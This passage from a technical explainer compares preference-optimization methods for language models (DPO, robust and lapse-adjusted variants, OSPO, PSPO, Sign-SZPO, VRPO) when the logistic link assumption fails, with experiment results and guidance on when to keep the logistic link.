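This substitution brings back part of the logistic assumption. If each kind of pair could have its own gap, the PoP-DPO loss would be minimized when each gap equalled the log-odds of the preference. In the running example with comparisons only against A, PoP-DPO therefore has the same optimum as DPO, including the full probit or lapse distortion. Kallus notes that his guarantee for RSPO covers exact ranking, not this version.

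The guarantees also differ in how much data they require. For one very flexible class of policies, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO. These are upper bounds, so the practical difference may be smaller.

### Two experiments with shifted links

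Kallus's synthetic experiment, in which DPO lost reward as the shift in the logistic links grew, also tested PSPO, OSPO and PoP-DPO, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, PoP-DPO lost reward as DPO did, although it offered some protection at small shifts. OSPO did best at every shift. PSPO got less reward than OSPO, but its reward changed little as the link changed.

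The set-up favours the new methods. The policy network had the same architecture as the network that defined the true reward, so the policy class contained the optimum, and one link applied to every pair. The largest shift is also extreme. For forced choices to produce it, annotators would have to consider two equally good actions tied 99.5% of the time.

In the language-model experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, at a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed similarly with a logistic link. The three new methods degraded less than DPO as the link changed. PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results. Their order in the synthetic test was nearly the reverse.

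Kallus calls this experiment small, and its design gives further reason for caution. Each run processed 100 batches of four comparisons, so its gradient updates used at most 400 of the 5,000 labelled pairs. PSPO refitted its link only every 50 steps. PSPO and OSPO mixed a 5% logistic component into their estimated links to keep gradients from vanishing. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set as the training comparisons. The results show that the methods can run on a language model, but not how they would compare with DPO after full-length training.

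### Adding a noise term

A developer who suspects a particular departure from the logistic link can model it directly. Let δ be the probability that a label is the reverse of the one Bradley–Terry would have produced. A lapse rate of 10% gives δ = 0.05, because half of the random answers match the Bradley–Terry label.

Three losses use this number in different ways. Write d for the fitted reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses (βs in DPO).

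- Conservative DPO, which Kruzhilov attributes to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, minimizes −(1 − δ) log σ(d) − δ log σ(−d).
- A lapse-adjusted likelihood, as in the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, minimizes −log(δ + (1 − 2δ)σ(d)).
- Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, minimizes [−(1 − δ) log σ(d) + δ log σ(−d)]/(1 − 2δ). Averaged over the reversed labels, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

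The table compares them with plain DPO. The second column gives the fitted difference between E and A when annotators judge that pair many times with a 10% lapse rate. The third shows what happens when a pair has only one label and the model can fit it freely.

| Loss | Fitted difference, E and A (true value 4) | Best difference for a single label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.65 | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 2.10 | 2.94 |
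| Lapse-adjusted likelihood | 4.00 | Infinite |
| Robust DPO | 4.00 | Infinite, and the loss has no lower limit |

Conservative DPO keeps differences finite, as IPO does, but it worsens the compression from lapses because it softens labels that the lapses have already softened. The other two losses remove the compression if the assumed rate is right, but they are as sensitive to an error in that rate as inverting the distortion curve was. With one label per pair, the robust DPO loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so it depends more than the others on early stopping or some other limit.

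None of these losses corrects for light-tailed noise.

### Learning from the sign of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* requires only that the link increases smoothly through one-half and is symmetric. Each update works as follows:

1. Add a small random vector to the policy's parameters to create a second policy.
2. Draw a batch of outputs from each policy and ask an annotator which batch is better on average.
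3. Repeat with new batches and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters along the random vector if the second policy wins, or in the opposite direction if it loses.

The update does not depend on the size of the majority, so the shape of the link does not distort it. However, the annotator must judge whole batches. Suppose one policy always produces B, with a true reward of 1, and another produces A 70% of the time and E 30% of the time, for a mean of 1.2. In comparisons of single responses under Bradley–Terry, the second policy wins only 47% of the time, so a majority vote would favour the worse policy. If annotators could judge the average quality of a very large batch, the second policy would win 55% of the time.

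The random vector also has to be the right size. If it is too small, annotators cannot tell the policies apart, and if it is too large, the reward may not rise in the winning direction.

*Sign-SZPO* tested the method on two simulated robots, with one comparison per update. The table gives the final returns, averaged over 50 seeds. The zeroth-order policy gradient also perturbs the policy at random, but it estimates the size of the improvement by inverting a logistic link. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy wins and assumes no link.

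| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic link | HalfCheetah, linear link | Hopper, logistic link | Hopper, linear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

With the linear link, Sign-SZPO had the highest return on both robots, 3% below its logistic-link return on HalfCheetah and 2% below it on Hopper. Assuming the wrong link may not explain all of the other methods' losses. On Hopper, the evolution strategy lost more than the zeroth-order policy gradient, even though the evolution strategy assumes no link. The linear link may also have changed how much information each comparison carried.

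The method is hard to apply to language models. It needs new comparisons at every update, so it cannot reuse an existing dataset. Its error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and for a model with 600 million parameters that square root is about 24,500. The method also maximizes the mean reward without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty would require weighing reward against divergence, which depends on the reward magnitudes that the method discards.

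### Reducing variance without changing the target

Some methods improve training when the preference model is wrong but leave the link error in place. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). They first train a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences, and it need not assign each response a single reward. They then train the usual reward model or policy on

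loss on the labelled pairs − predicted loss on those pairs + predicted loss on new pairs,

where the auxiliary model supplies the predictions and the reference policy generates the new pairs. If the labelled pairs also came from that policy, the last two terms cancel on average, so the loss has the same minimum as before. With a 10% lapse rate and comparisons only against A, VRPO would still put E 2.65 above A, not 4.

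The new pairs help by lowering the variance of the fitted rewards. When the model is wrong, these rewards depend on which pairs happen to be in the dataset, and the new pairs average out some of that variation. The theory predicts no gain in large samples if the model is right.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's about 80% of the time. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of the reference policy. VRPO also beat DPO on simulated film reviews whose labels followed Bradley–Terry, where the theory predicts no large-sample advantage. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences badly. The win rates may therefore partly reflect generally better training rather than robustness to a wrong preference model.

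### Separating β from the learning rate in DPO

Kruzhilov's method, published in August 2026, addresses a different problem, the factor of β in DPO's gradient that slows training when β is small. He replaces the loss −log σ(βs) with

(1/β) log((1 + exp(−βs))/2).

For any β > 0, both losses have the same optimum. The gradient's size changes from βσ(−βs) to σ(−βs). At the start of training, when s = 0, the new size is 0.5 for every β, while ordinary DPO gives 0.005 at β = 0.01. The developer can then set the learning rate and the assumed amount of annotator noise separately.

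The rescaled loss also makes runs with different β easier to compare. On UltraFeedback, two ordinary DPO runs, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had almost identical validation losses. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. The rescaled loss clearly distinguished the two runs. It does not change the optimum, so it does not correct a wrong link, but it helps a developer avoid mistaking slow training for a link problem.

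### When to keep the logistic link

| Method | Assumed link | Comparisons needed | Main weakness in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | Existing dataset | Unlimited gaps on unanimous labels |
| Lapse-adjusted or robust DPO | Logistic with a known lapse rate | Existing dataset | Sensitive to the assumed rate at wide gaps |
| PSPO | Any non-decreasing curve | Existing dataset, rich in triples | Rough loss surface |
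| OSPO | Any smooth increasing curve | Existing dataset, rich in triples | Noisy link estimates, possible sign reversal |
| PoP-DPO | Symmetric, with some logistic bias | Existing dataset, rich in triples | Loses robustness at large departures |
| Sign-SZPO | Any smooth, increasing, symmetric curve | New ones at every update | Random search over many parameters |
| VRPO | Usually logistic | Existing dataset and a known reference policy | Exploding gradients with the usual loss in one test |

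The logistic link is a sensible default when annotators compare a broad mix of pairs and the developer sets β by a KL budget. Most of the link error is then in the scale, which the budget corrects. In the running example with a probit link and all pairs compared equally often, rescaling alone nearly restored the true rewards, so a free link would have corrected almost nothing more.

A developer can also reasonably keep the logistic link if the system only uses best-of-n and the rewards rank responses correctly. If annotators compared every response with one baseline, collecting comparisons between other responses would help more than relaxing the link assumption. If the link differs between types of prompt, the developer would need a separate link for each type and enough comparisons to estimate each one.

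Training without an assumed link is more promising when triple tests reject the logistic link consistently across prompts and the responses to a prompt differ widely in quality. Even then, a developer may not need to estimate the link throughout training. Kallus suggests fitting an initial policy, estimating the link once from its gaps, and retraining with that link fixed. This uses an ordinary classification loss, but he has not yet proved how well it works. Yamasaki's simulations give some support for stopping after one round, since models whose link was updated once usually predicted new comparisons best.
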